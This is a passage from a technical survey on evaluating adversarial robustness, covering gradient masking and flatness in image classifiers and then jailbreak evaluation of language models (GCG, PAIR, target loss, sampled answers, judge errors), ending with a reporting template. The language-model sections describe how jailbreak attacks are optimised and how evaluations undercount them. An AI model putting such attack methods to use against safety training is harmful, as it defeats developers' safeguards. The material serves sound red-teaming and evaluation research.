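Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) were less critical of the method in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They found that two variants that need less compute only made the attack's optimisation harder. The full method might provide some robustness, especially alongside adversarial training, but much less than its designers had claimed. The results depended heavily on PGD's settings, so a plot of one run with one step size would have been weak evidence, however smooth it looked.

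Rescaling the logits can also change the shape of an attack curve, even though it leaves every decision unchanged. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50, which rescales the logits if the layer has no separate bias term. They recorded the trajectories of a weak 25-step ℓ2 attack on the original network, which kept 90.33 per cent accuracy under the attack, and then measured each scaled network's loss along them.

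With a factor of 0.5, the loss on their example image rose steadily from the first step. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for most of the run and then shot up. A calculation for two labels reproduces the effect:

| Margin before scaling | Loss, factor 0.25 | Loss, factor 1 | Loss, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
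| −1 | 0.826 | 1.313 | 10.000 |

All three models start giving wrong answers at the same input. An evaluator who saw only the first two rows of the last column might conclude that the attack had no effect, even though the margin had already halved.

Trapdoor defences give the attack good gradients towards the wrong target. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) trained a network to respond strongly to planted patterns. Gradient-based attacks tend to converge on those patterns because the patterns are an easy way to change the label. A detector then rejects inputs that produce the internal activity characteristic of the patterns. The attack loss can therefore rise smoothly to a high value, and the classifier can give the wrong label, even though the attack fails against the defence as a whole.

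*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) presents an attack that avoids the planted solutions. It reduced the detection rate of the basic version of the defence to zero while keeping the change within the original size limits. The designers amended the defence in response. The transfer-failure indicator could have flagged the original kind of attack, because that attack's results fool the classifier but not the classifier and detector together. The loss curve could not have revealed this problem, because it shows only the quantity that the attacker chose to maximise.

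### The case for local linearity

There is a version of the smoothness argument that is mathematically sound. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget. With g for the gradient at the clean image x, the measure is

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − ⟨δ, g⟩ |.

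Under an ℓ∞ budget, the straight-line prediction rises by at most ε‖g‖₁. The actual loss differs from the prediction by at most γ, so the worst-case loss lies between two limits:

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ.

An FGSM step goes to the point in the budget where the linear approximation predicts the highest loss. The actual loss there is at most γ below that prediction, and the loss anywhere in the budget is at most γ above it, so one step comes within 2γ of the worst case. This bound makes the second step of the smoothness argument precise, because it shows that when the loss is nearly linear throughout the budget, even a one-step attack falls only slightly short of the maximum loss.

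The limits also show why linearity alone does not make a model robust. Take a two-label model with a clean loss of 0.10 and γ = 0.05. If ε‖g‖₁ is 0.20, the worst-case loss is at most 0.35 and the model classifies every allowed input correctly. A steeper loss with the same γ is just as close to linear, but if ε‖g‖₁ is 1.50, the worst-case loss is at least 1.55 and the model misclassifies at least one allowed input.

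Qin and colleagues accordingly penalised both γ and the predicted rise in loss during training. They reported 47 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 under a strong white-box attack. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) instead limits the largest gradient anywhere in the region. This controls steepness directly, because

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ ε · max over x′ within the budget of ‖∇L(x′)‖₁.

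The linear classifier with weights of 0.05 shows how the two measures differ. Its margin is linear, so γ for the margin is zero, but its gradient is large everywhere.

Smoothness has practical value during training too, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed when they used a gradient-consistency penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

Like the largest gradient in the region, γ is a maximum over every allowed input. In a deep network, the evaluator has to search for it with an optimiser, which can miss the worst departure from linearity just as an attack can miss the worst loss. Any value the search finds is a lower bound on γ, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. A single attack trajectory is even weaker evidence, because it tests the linear prediction only at the few points it visits.

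### Flatness in the weights

The measures so far describe how the loss changes when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Much of the literature on "flat" loss surfaces instead concerns how the loss changes when the weights change. A test-time attacker cannot alter the weights, so this kind of flatness has no direct connection to the threat model, although it may be related to how well robustness generalises to new images.

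Stutz and colleagues measured it for a large set of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They changed the weights of each layer at random by up to half their norm, attacked the images again, and recorded the average rise in adversarial loss. They also measured the rise for the worst weight change they could find in a much smaller neighbourhood. A low value means a flat surface:

| Training method | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Rise in loss, random weight changes | Rise in loss, worst weight change |
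|---|---|---|---|
| With extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks flat regions | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| With a different activation function (SiLU) | 40.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| With label smoothing | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the networks, the rise under random changes had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial test loss, compared with 0.54 for the rise under the worst change. Solutions also became less flat as robust overfitting set in, and stopping early led to flatter ones.

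The relationship between flatness and robustness is useful for designing training methods, but too loose for judging a single network. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network in the table under random weight changes, but training with extra unlabelled images gave almost ten points more robust accuracy. The SiLU network was the least flat under random weight changes and still did better than the one with label smoothing. Flatness and robustness are also both measured with PGD, so the same error could affect both. If a network masks its gradients, its adversarial loss could appear low before and after the weights change, which would make the network look both robust and flat.

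Flatness measures can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Stutz and colleagues tested one common measure, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, or the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. It was 1,990 for a model trained with ordinary adversarial training. Rescaling the weights in ways that left robustness unchanged changed it to 505 or 7,936, depending on the rescaling. Their own measures avoid this problem by scaling each weight change to the size of the weights.

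Random directions can be misleading in weight space, as they are in image space. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter language model in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They estimated with 99 per cent confidence that moving its weights a given distance would leave its score on a safety test unchanged in more than 90 per cent of random directions. But a short move in the worst direction destroyed the capabilities of every model they examined.

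### Flat regions full of adversarial examples

Walter and colleagues measured flatness in the last-layer weights at each point along an attack. For that layer, their measure, which they call relative sharpness, has a simple form:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²,

where w is the last layer's weights, pⱼ is the probability of label j, and the φᵢ are the features that the rest of the network passes to that layer. Only the middle factor depends on the model's confidence. With two labels, it is 0.50 when the model is undecided and 0.02 when it gives one label a probability of 0.99. The factor is the same whether that label is right or wrong.

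A successful attack should therefore pass through a sharp region and end in a flat one. Walter and colleagues observed this with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255 on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Sharpness peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising and then levelled off. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "uncanny valley" because the model's predictions there are stable and confident but wrong.

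In an earlier preprint, *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 PGD steps at 12/255. The attack reached a flat region of the loss surface later on networks trained at small budgets than on an ordinary network. On networks trained above 5/255, it was still in a sharp region at the last step. A flat surface at the end of an attack may therefore indicate that the attack has succeeded completely, while a sharp one may indicate a more robust network.

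Walter and colleagues also tried to derive a robustness guarantee from flatness. A small change in the features has the same effect as a suitable change in the last layer's weights, so a bound on curvature with respect to those weights might limit the damage from a change to the image. They state in their abstract that flatness implies local but not global robustness, and they did not intend the bound to be tight in practice.

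In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) also disputes the local guarantee. The published bound omits the slope of the loss on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. But at a minimum only the average slope over the training set has to be zero, so individual examples can have nonzero slopes that cancel out. Opazo's counterexample has three identical training inputs, two with one label and one with the other. The best possible model gives the majority label a probability of two thirds. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a majority example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the published bound allows.

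Omitting the slope term also matters in trained networks. Opazo moved the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 ResNets by 0.1 per cent of their length, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The loss rose by more than the bound's main curvature term for every network and image. In the median case, the missing slope term was 10.6 times as large as that curvature term.

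A second objection is that κ can change when the model's behaviour does not. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every label shifts all the logits equally, which leaves every probability unchanged. But it also changes ‖w‖, and so can make κ arbitrarily large. Even the standard convention of setting one label's weights to zero doubles κ on average, compared with weights centred on zero. The effect was much smaller when the weights were left as training produced them. In five ordinary ResNets, κ started 10 to 12 per cent above its centred value and moved closer to it during training.

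Opazo's corrected bound restores the slope. For a change d to the features, with g_h for the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D for the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two labels,

increase in loss ≤ ‖d‖·‖g_h‖ + (D²/8)·‖d‖².

Like the limits based on local linearity, this bound needs both the steepness of the loss and its curvature. It holds for any change to the features, but a guarantee for changes to the image also requires a proven limit on how far those changes can move the features.

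## Applying the checks to language models

The measures described so far assume that an attacker changes an input in small steps and that an evaluator recognises an error by comparing two labels. Neither assumption holds for language models, whose inputs and outputs are text. The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack works. This corresponds roughly to one minus robust accuracy.

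*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Two of the five warning signs of masked gradients also lose their meaning, because they depend on a perturbation budget.

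### Discrete search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot move a token a small distance along a gradient. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box attack, therefore uses the gradient only to pick candidate replacement tokens, then runs the model on a sample of them to see which one helps. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), GCG by default uses 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request, or 512 trials for each gradient.

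If the loss stops improving, the evaluator learns only that none of the replacements tried was better. With 20 adjustable tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to change one token, and 512 trials cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. FOSC has no direct counterpart here because its formula assumes that small moves are possible. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of discrete optimisation as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

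### Target loss and harm

The harm in a full answer has no differentiable formula, so most gradient attacks optimise a substitute. They choose a phrase with which a compliant answer might begin, and try to make the model more likely to produce it. For a phrase of m tokens,

target loss = −(1/m) · Σᵢ log p(token i, given the prompt and the earlier tokens).

The attack loss is the negative of this quantity, so progress appears as a falling target-loss curve. Two invented requests, each with a ten-token target phrase, illustrate how the curve can mislead in both directions:

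| | Target loss | Probability of the phrase | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A, start | 2.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Refusal |
| Request A, end | 0.1 | 0.37 | The phrase, then a refusal |
| Request B, start | 3.0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Refusal |
| Request B, end | 2.9 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | Harmful answer with a different opening |

The curve for A looks like that of a successful attack, but the answer is as harmless as before. The curve for B is almost flat, although the attack has worked.

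Beyer and colleagues point out that models can recover as A does, by producing the whole target phrase and then continuing safely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares human ratings of answers from different stages of several attacks, and finds that harmfulness changed little as the attacks progressed. However, people rated only answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most refusals. The attacks may still have turned refusals into answers, even if later answers were no more harmful than earlier ones.

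Conversely, a high target loss can make a model look more robust than it is, because it does not mean that the model will refuse. Beyer and colleagues measured the target loss on a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. Several safety-trained models had extremely high losses, probably because their training had discouraged the target's style of opening. R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, is fairly resistant to other attacks that use the same target phrases but remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request.

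Changing the objective can also change the result. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Geisler and colleagues raised the success rate against a defended model from 2 to 50 per cent by replacing the target phrase with an objective based on whole answers. That attack learns from a judge's scores, so some of the gain may come from answers that fool the judge.

A target-loss curve can still expose a coding error. Llama 2 begins each reply with a whitespace token that is invisible in the printed text. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with this token included in the target and with it wrongly omitted. With the token, the loss quickly fell to less than half that of the faulty version. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91 per cent of requests with the token and 63 per cent without it.

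Ordinary differences in set-up also affect an attack's success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, five reasonable versions of GCG had success rates between 71 and 85 per cent. Each rate comes from 100 requests and has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

### Sampled answers

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Most robustness evaluations use a temperature of zero, which reduces noise but misses answers that real users could receive.

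In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures. For 18 to 28 per cent of requests, depending on the model, the label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) varied between answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the label based on many samples 92.5 per cent of the time. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when combining temperatures.

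Those numbers are suitable for finding a model's typical answer but too small for finding rare failures. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01, ten attempts will all miss the problem 90 per cent of the time.

Two models with the same average p over requests can differ greatly in how often repeated attempts succeed. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 20 per cent of the time. The first always gives harmful answers to a fifth of requests and never to the rest, so 49 attempts per request succeed on only 20 per cent of requests. The second has a 20 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, so 49 attempts per request succeed on nearly all requests.

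In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in Llama 2. The success rate of single answers stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Sampling makes it harder to tell whether an attack is making progress. If the evaluator samples one answer after each revision of a prompt, a first success at step 80 may result from repeated sampling rather than from the revisions. Sending the unmodified request the same number of times provides a baseline. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 2 7B produced no successes when asked each of 50 unmodified requests once. After 100 attempts per request, an automated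 judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual review found at least one for about 42 per cent.

### Judge errors

For an image classifier, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Language-model evaluations don't have this guarantee because another program, often a language model, judges whether each answer is harmful. The judge can make the attacked model look less robust than it is by flagging harmless answers, or more robust by missing harmful ones.

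For single answers, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured success = TPR · s + FPR · (1 − s),

where s is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Their example has two models with a true success rate of 50 per cent and a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. A TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 give a measured rate of 60 per cent for one model. For the other, 0.76 and 0.16 give 46 per cent. The models appear to differ by 14 points, although they are equally vulnerable.

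Nguyen and colleagues used three judging methods on the same attacks. The rates below combine 50 requests on each of three small models:

| Attack | Check for refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review merely translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The classifier was more lenient than the language-model judge on translation and stricter on the other two attacks, so no single correction could reconcile their results.

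Judges also agree poorly with human ratings. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges performed close to chance on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The samples included only answers that another judge had flagged, which excluded most of the easy cases. The result shows that judges are unreliable on the apparent successes that determine an attack's score, though they may be better at recognising plain refusals.

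Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that the judges' measured attack success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks. They also re-examined a published comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. When scored by the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5 per cent and Claude 78.9 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the figures at 92 and 90 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38).

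A low success rate can also come from judge error. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing features of an answer, such as its style, could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers a judge missed.

### Success against query budget

Plotting success against the number of answers generated makes the effect of repeated attempts visible. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B with different limits:

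| Attack | Original limit | Success | Revised limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenarios | 1 answer | 32% | 5 answers | 66% |
| Rewriting | 25 answers | 64% | 5 answers | 16% |

The ranking reversed in the revised test, which changed the limit on answers but also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one. An evaluator should therefore log the number of starting points as well as the number of answers.

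Computation should be counted separately from answers, because comparing GCG and PAIR by answers alone would hide most of GCG's computation. GCG makes 256,000 forward passes but may test only one final answer. PAIR generates up to 60 answers from the attacked model and 60 texts from the model that rewrites the request. At 500 tokens each, those 120 texts would take about 60,000 forward passes.

A stronger attack may still exist after the success curve levels off, just as it may after the attack loss settles. A rising curve can also mislead if the judge makes mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, independently each time, has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Measured success can therefore keep rising with more attempts even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

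### Repeated samples and stopping rules

Many evaluations stop at the first answer that the judge flags. If the judge is wrong, the evaluator records a false success and the attack stops before it can find a real one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. If 30 per cent of flagged answers are harmful, five independent ones have an 83 per cent chance of including at least one real success. Answers to the same request often share the same fault, so the actual chance is probably lower.

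Setting the number of samples in advance and saving every answer avoids early stopping and lets the evaluator change the judge later. It also gives the whole success curve for repeated attempts at a fixed prompt. If c of n saved answers are harmful, the chance that a random selection of K contains at least one is

1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With three harmful answers in 100, a single answer has a 3 per cent chance of being harmful, and ten answers have a 27 per cent chance of including one. If none of the 100 is harmful, a rate of up to about 3 per cent remains plausible.

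The log should also include the definition of the success rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the share of individual answers that break the rules, and reports the same share for unmodified requests. Many papers instead count a request as a success if any of its answers breaks the rules. If every request gets 100 answers and three of them break the rules, the success rate is 3 per cent under the first definition and 100 per cent under the second.

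### Agreement between judges

Running the judge several times on the same attack output can show how much of the result depends on chance. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave ten harmful verdicts in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with one verdict, although the test set had only ten requests. With the judge's temperature at zero, the number of verdicts made no difference, which suggests that the judge's randomness caused the drop.

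A judge can give the same wrong rating every time, and several judges can make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but often contradicted the human ratings. Disagreement between judges helps to choose which answers people should review, but people should also review some answers on which all the judges agree. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

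### Different kinds of attacker

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares attacks using 11,100 answers that people reviewed in two rounds. Across 11 model configurations, some of the success rates were:

| Kind of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 4.9% |
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | 6.7% |
| Rewriting with feedback (PAIR) | 19.4% |
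| Conversation over several turns | 35.0% |
| Random search using output probabilities | 45.5% |
| Rewriting in another tense | 47.8% |

An evaluator who ran only GCG might have concluded that attacks add less than two points to the baseline. Random search, which uses no gradients, did far better. In an image evaluation, this would be a sign of masked gradients. With a language model, the cause could also be the discrete input, a poor target phrase or a different query budget.

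Human attackers remain an important comparison for automated attacks. Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, report that people still found worse failures than automated methods did, partly because persuasion and long conversations are hard to express as an objective for an optimiser. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks could defeat published defences that had seemed robust in their original evaluations.

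## Deciding what to report beside robust accuracy

Readers cannot tell from a published robust accuracy alone whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak. Loss curves and other diagnostics can help, but researchers disagree about how much weight to give them, and a paper has room for only some of them.

### The case for publishing diagnostics

Most defences never get a second evaluation. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones. They therefore ask researchers to publish all their attack settings, their code and the exact weights they tested. Without these, a critic has to rebuild the defence first. Re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defences took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as evaluating them.

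Detailed results also let outsiders check an evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of ensemble diversity because of two odd results in the original paper. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, with a robust accuracy of 30.4 per cent compared with 27.8 per cent. The basic iterative method, which is PGD started from the clean image, also tended to be more effective than PGD started from a random point. Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early, and the published settings confirmed that they had run for only ten steps.

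The k-winners-take-all paper reported 50.0 per cent accuracy for an adversarially trained version of the defence, after attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts, but included no curve of accuracy against budget. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps on the defence, the loss fluctuated widely and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of that loss would have given readers reason to doubt the reported accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, the adversarially trained version's accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent.

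Pintor and colleagues argue that written guidelines are not enough because researchers mostly neglect them. As evidence, they say that the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues broke came out after the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, but at least one, based on sparse Fourier transforms, came out the year before the guidelines. Pintor and colleagues propose that software compute the indicators of failure automatically.

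### When a passed check becomes a proof

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Almost all of the thirteen defences they re-evaluated had been tested this way, yet every one lost much of its claimed accuracy. The sample does not give a general failure rate, because they chose defences that illustrated different ideas. But they reported on every defence they selected, so they did not leave out any that survived.

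A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how the new defence differed. Another was to treat a reassuring plot as proof. For example, a defence based on error-correcting codes combined many networks so that errors by a few would not change the answer, and its designers reported 57 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.031. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and called the decline "crucial evidence" that they were not relying on gradient masking.

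However, the curve still showed nearly 40 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn any image solid grey, so a ten-class model should get no more than about 10 per cent right. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same curve as a sign of gradient masking, and found that a chain of logarithms and exponentials was making the gradients unstable. Removing that chain and changing the loss reduced accuracy to below 20 per cent. Targeting each wrong label from five random starts, and counting a success at any step, reduced it to below 5 per cent. Others could correct the designers' misreading of the plot because it was public.

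A loss curve would have been less help with a detector by Roth and colleagues, which rejects images whose logits change too much under random noise. They reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks at ε = 8/255. Standard PGD makes the model unusually confident, which the detector picks up, so an attack could converge perfectly and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the image's logits to those of a clean image from another class. Depending on the version, the detector caught 10 or 17 per cent of these attacks, and none after they added EOT. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that reporting little beyond detection rates, as the original paper did, could itself be a warning sign.

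Durgule found similar loss curves on networks of different robustness and recommends that trajectory measurements supplement robust accuracy, not replace it. The thirteen re-evaluations support this limited role. A diagnostic can give a reason to distrust an attack, but only a successful attack can lower the measured accuracy.

### Cost, selective plotting and tuning

The logging needed for fuller reporting adds almost no computation, and the extra attacks usually need much less than training. Adversarial training with PGD-10 on 49,000 images for 200 epochs needs about 108 million gradient computations. Running PGD-200 from ten starting points on 1,000 test images needs 2 million, and a gradient-free attack with 5,000 queries on each of 200 images adds a million forward passes. Together, the two attacks add about 2 per cent to the computation. For defences that are slow to run, such as diffusion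 purification, the evaluator can test fewer images and report a wider margin of error.

Quick screening can make some of these runs unnecessary. Talluri proposes checking for gradient masking with FOSC, and estimating robustness from how well a network's internal features separate the classes, before running slower attacks. Talluri reports that the second measure is about 30 times faster than PGD, and that 92 per cent of the flagged configurations did have masked gradients. That percentage does not measure how many masked networks passed the screen, which matters more if the evaluator skips the strong attacks on networks that pass.

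Expert time is harder to save. Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be designed for a particular defence. The software from Pintor and colleagues is consistent with this, since it detects failures but leaves the harder repairs to people.

Selective plotting is a second objection. If one image in twenty gives a smooth loss curve, a random sample of 60 images has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and researchers can publish only that curve. Selection can also happen for sensible reasons. Durgule left out the trajectories at ε = 0.2 on the grounds that all three networks showed informative behaviour at the smaller budget. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating how they chose their examples, plotting quantiles over all inputs and releasing the logs.

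Designers can also tune a defence until it passes the checks, even without meaning to deceive anyone. If a check catches 90 per cent of masked defences, a designer who keeps changing a masked defence and rechecking it has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The best protection is an attack that the designer did not use during development, ideally run by somebody else on the released weights. Reporting how many versions failed the checks also helps readers judge a pass.

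### A reporting template

Carlini and colleagues sort their own checklist into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. The template below borrows from their list but changes some priorities. These items are required for every evaluation:

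| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Norm, budget, attacker's goal and knowledge, any secret or random values | Readers need it to test the claim |
| Attack design | Code version, loss, steps and step size; which part of the defence might stop a standard attack, and how this attack deals with it | A loss curve cannot reveal a wrong objective |
| Accuracy | Clean accuracy and the share of inputs that survive every attack, with a 95 per cent interval | This is the lowest upper bound that the attacks support |
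| Success against budget | Accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to reach zero | It would have exposed the error-correcting codes |
| Success against steps | Accuracy at, for example, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps | It exposes runs that stopped too early |
| Restarts | Accuracy after one, two, five and ten starting points | It shows whether more starts would help |
| Per-input distributions | Quantiles of the final margin, and the share of inputs whose loss was still rising near the end | An average can hide a minority of failures |
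| Gradient checks | Share of inputs with a zero gradient, and quantiles of the gradient norm | They catch attacks that never moved |
| Gradient-free comparison | Number of inputs that only the gradient-free attack fooled | It can find examples that masked gradients hide |
| Code and weights | The exact model that the paper tested | Others can try new attacks |

Carlini and colleagues place convergence tests and gradient-free attacks in their second group and per-input results in their third. This report requires them all because they catch common faults with little computation, and a gradient-free attack can be run on a subset of the images. As a guide to how many steps the plot of success against steps should cover, in their experience white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published case needed a million. A real attacker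 who can run 100 steps can usually run 1,000.

The accuracy row calls for pooling attacks input by input. If s(a, x) is 1 when the model survives attack a on input x, and 0 otherwise, then over n inputs

pooled accuracy = (1/n) · Σₓ minₐ s(a, x) ≤ minₐ [ (1/n) · Σₓ s(a, x) ].

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the single best attack. Carlini and colleagues note that the two sides are often close in practice, but pooling also prevents a paper from comparing two defences under two different attacks.

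Their checklist has no item on sampling error. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen inputs, the 95 per cent interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval from the normal approximation extends about 10 points either way for 100 inputs, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000. The approximation fails near zero. If the network classifies none of 100 inputs correctly under attack, the interval has zero width, although the true rate could be about 3 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. Neither interval accounts for a weak attack or for differences between training runs, so a comparison of training methods should also include several networks trained with each method.

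Three more items are required only for certain defences:

- **Training on attacked inputs:** plot clean and robust accuracy on held-out images under a strong attack that training did not use, and state how the paper chose its checkpoint. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack it trains against.
- **Randomness:** report accuracy as the number of random draws per step doubles, until it stops falling.
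- **Rejecting inputs:** plot the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly rejected.

The remaining measurements can be optional. Loss curves for individual images, FOSC and the cosine between gradients help locate a fault, but good values add little confidence beyond the required checks. A planted adversarial example is a stronger test where the architecture allows it. Transfer attacks take little effort and are worth including, but surviving one is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best of these attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50 per cent.

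### An invented defence

Suppose a paper proposes a new defence for CIFAR-10 and reports 62 per cent robust accuracy. The defence and all its figures are invented. A reviewer fills in the template from the paper, which used 1,000 test images and a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm throughout:

| Item | What the paper reports | Reviewer's note |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box, untargeted, no secrets | Complete |
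| Clean accuracy | 88% | Acceptable |
| PGD-10, one start | 62% (59–65%) | Too short |
| PGD-200, one start | 41% (38–44%) | May still be falling |
| Transfer attack from an undefended copy | 23% (20–26%) | Better than the white-box attacks |
| Attack design | "Uses the full gradient" | Does not say what might block it |
| Budget curve, restarts, per-input results | None | Missing |
| Gradient checks, gradient-free attack | None | Missing |
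| Training curve | Smooth fall in loss under PGD-10 | Same attack as in training |
| Code and weights | Promised on publication | Needed for the review |

The reviewer should reject the 62 per cent figure. The fall to 41 per cent under PGD-200 shows that ten steps were too few. All three attacks stayed within the same budget, so every adversarial example counts, and the transfer attack shows that accuracy on these 1,000 images under the worst allowed change is at most 23 per cent. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 41 and 23 per cent, because the transfer attack found adversarial examples for at least 180 images where PGD-200 found none.

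The model originally classified 88 of every 100 images correctly, and the transfer attack succeeded on at least 65 of those 88, or 74 per cent. Such attacks usually have a far lower success rate. This suggests that the defence did little to the model except make its gradients less useful. The second of the five warning signs is therefore present, but it does not prove masking, because PGD-200 may have used a poor step size or loss.

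Nor is 23 per cent an estimate of the defence's robustness. The images that survive PGD-200 may not be the ones that survive the transfer attack, so the pooled accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 23 per cent. The reviewer should ask for that number first, because it needs no new attack. The next requests, in order, are:

1. Compute the attack loss at the transferred images that PGD-200 missed. If it is higher than PGD-200's best loss on the same image, the search got stuck. If it is lower even though the model is wrong, the loss is a poor guide and the evaluator should try the margin.
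2. Start PGD from those transferred images, and rerun it from ten random points with several step sizes.
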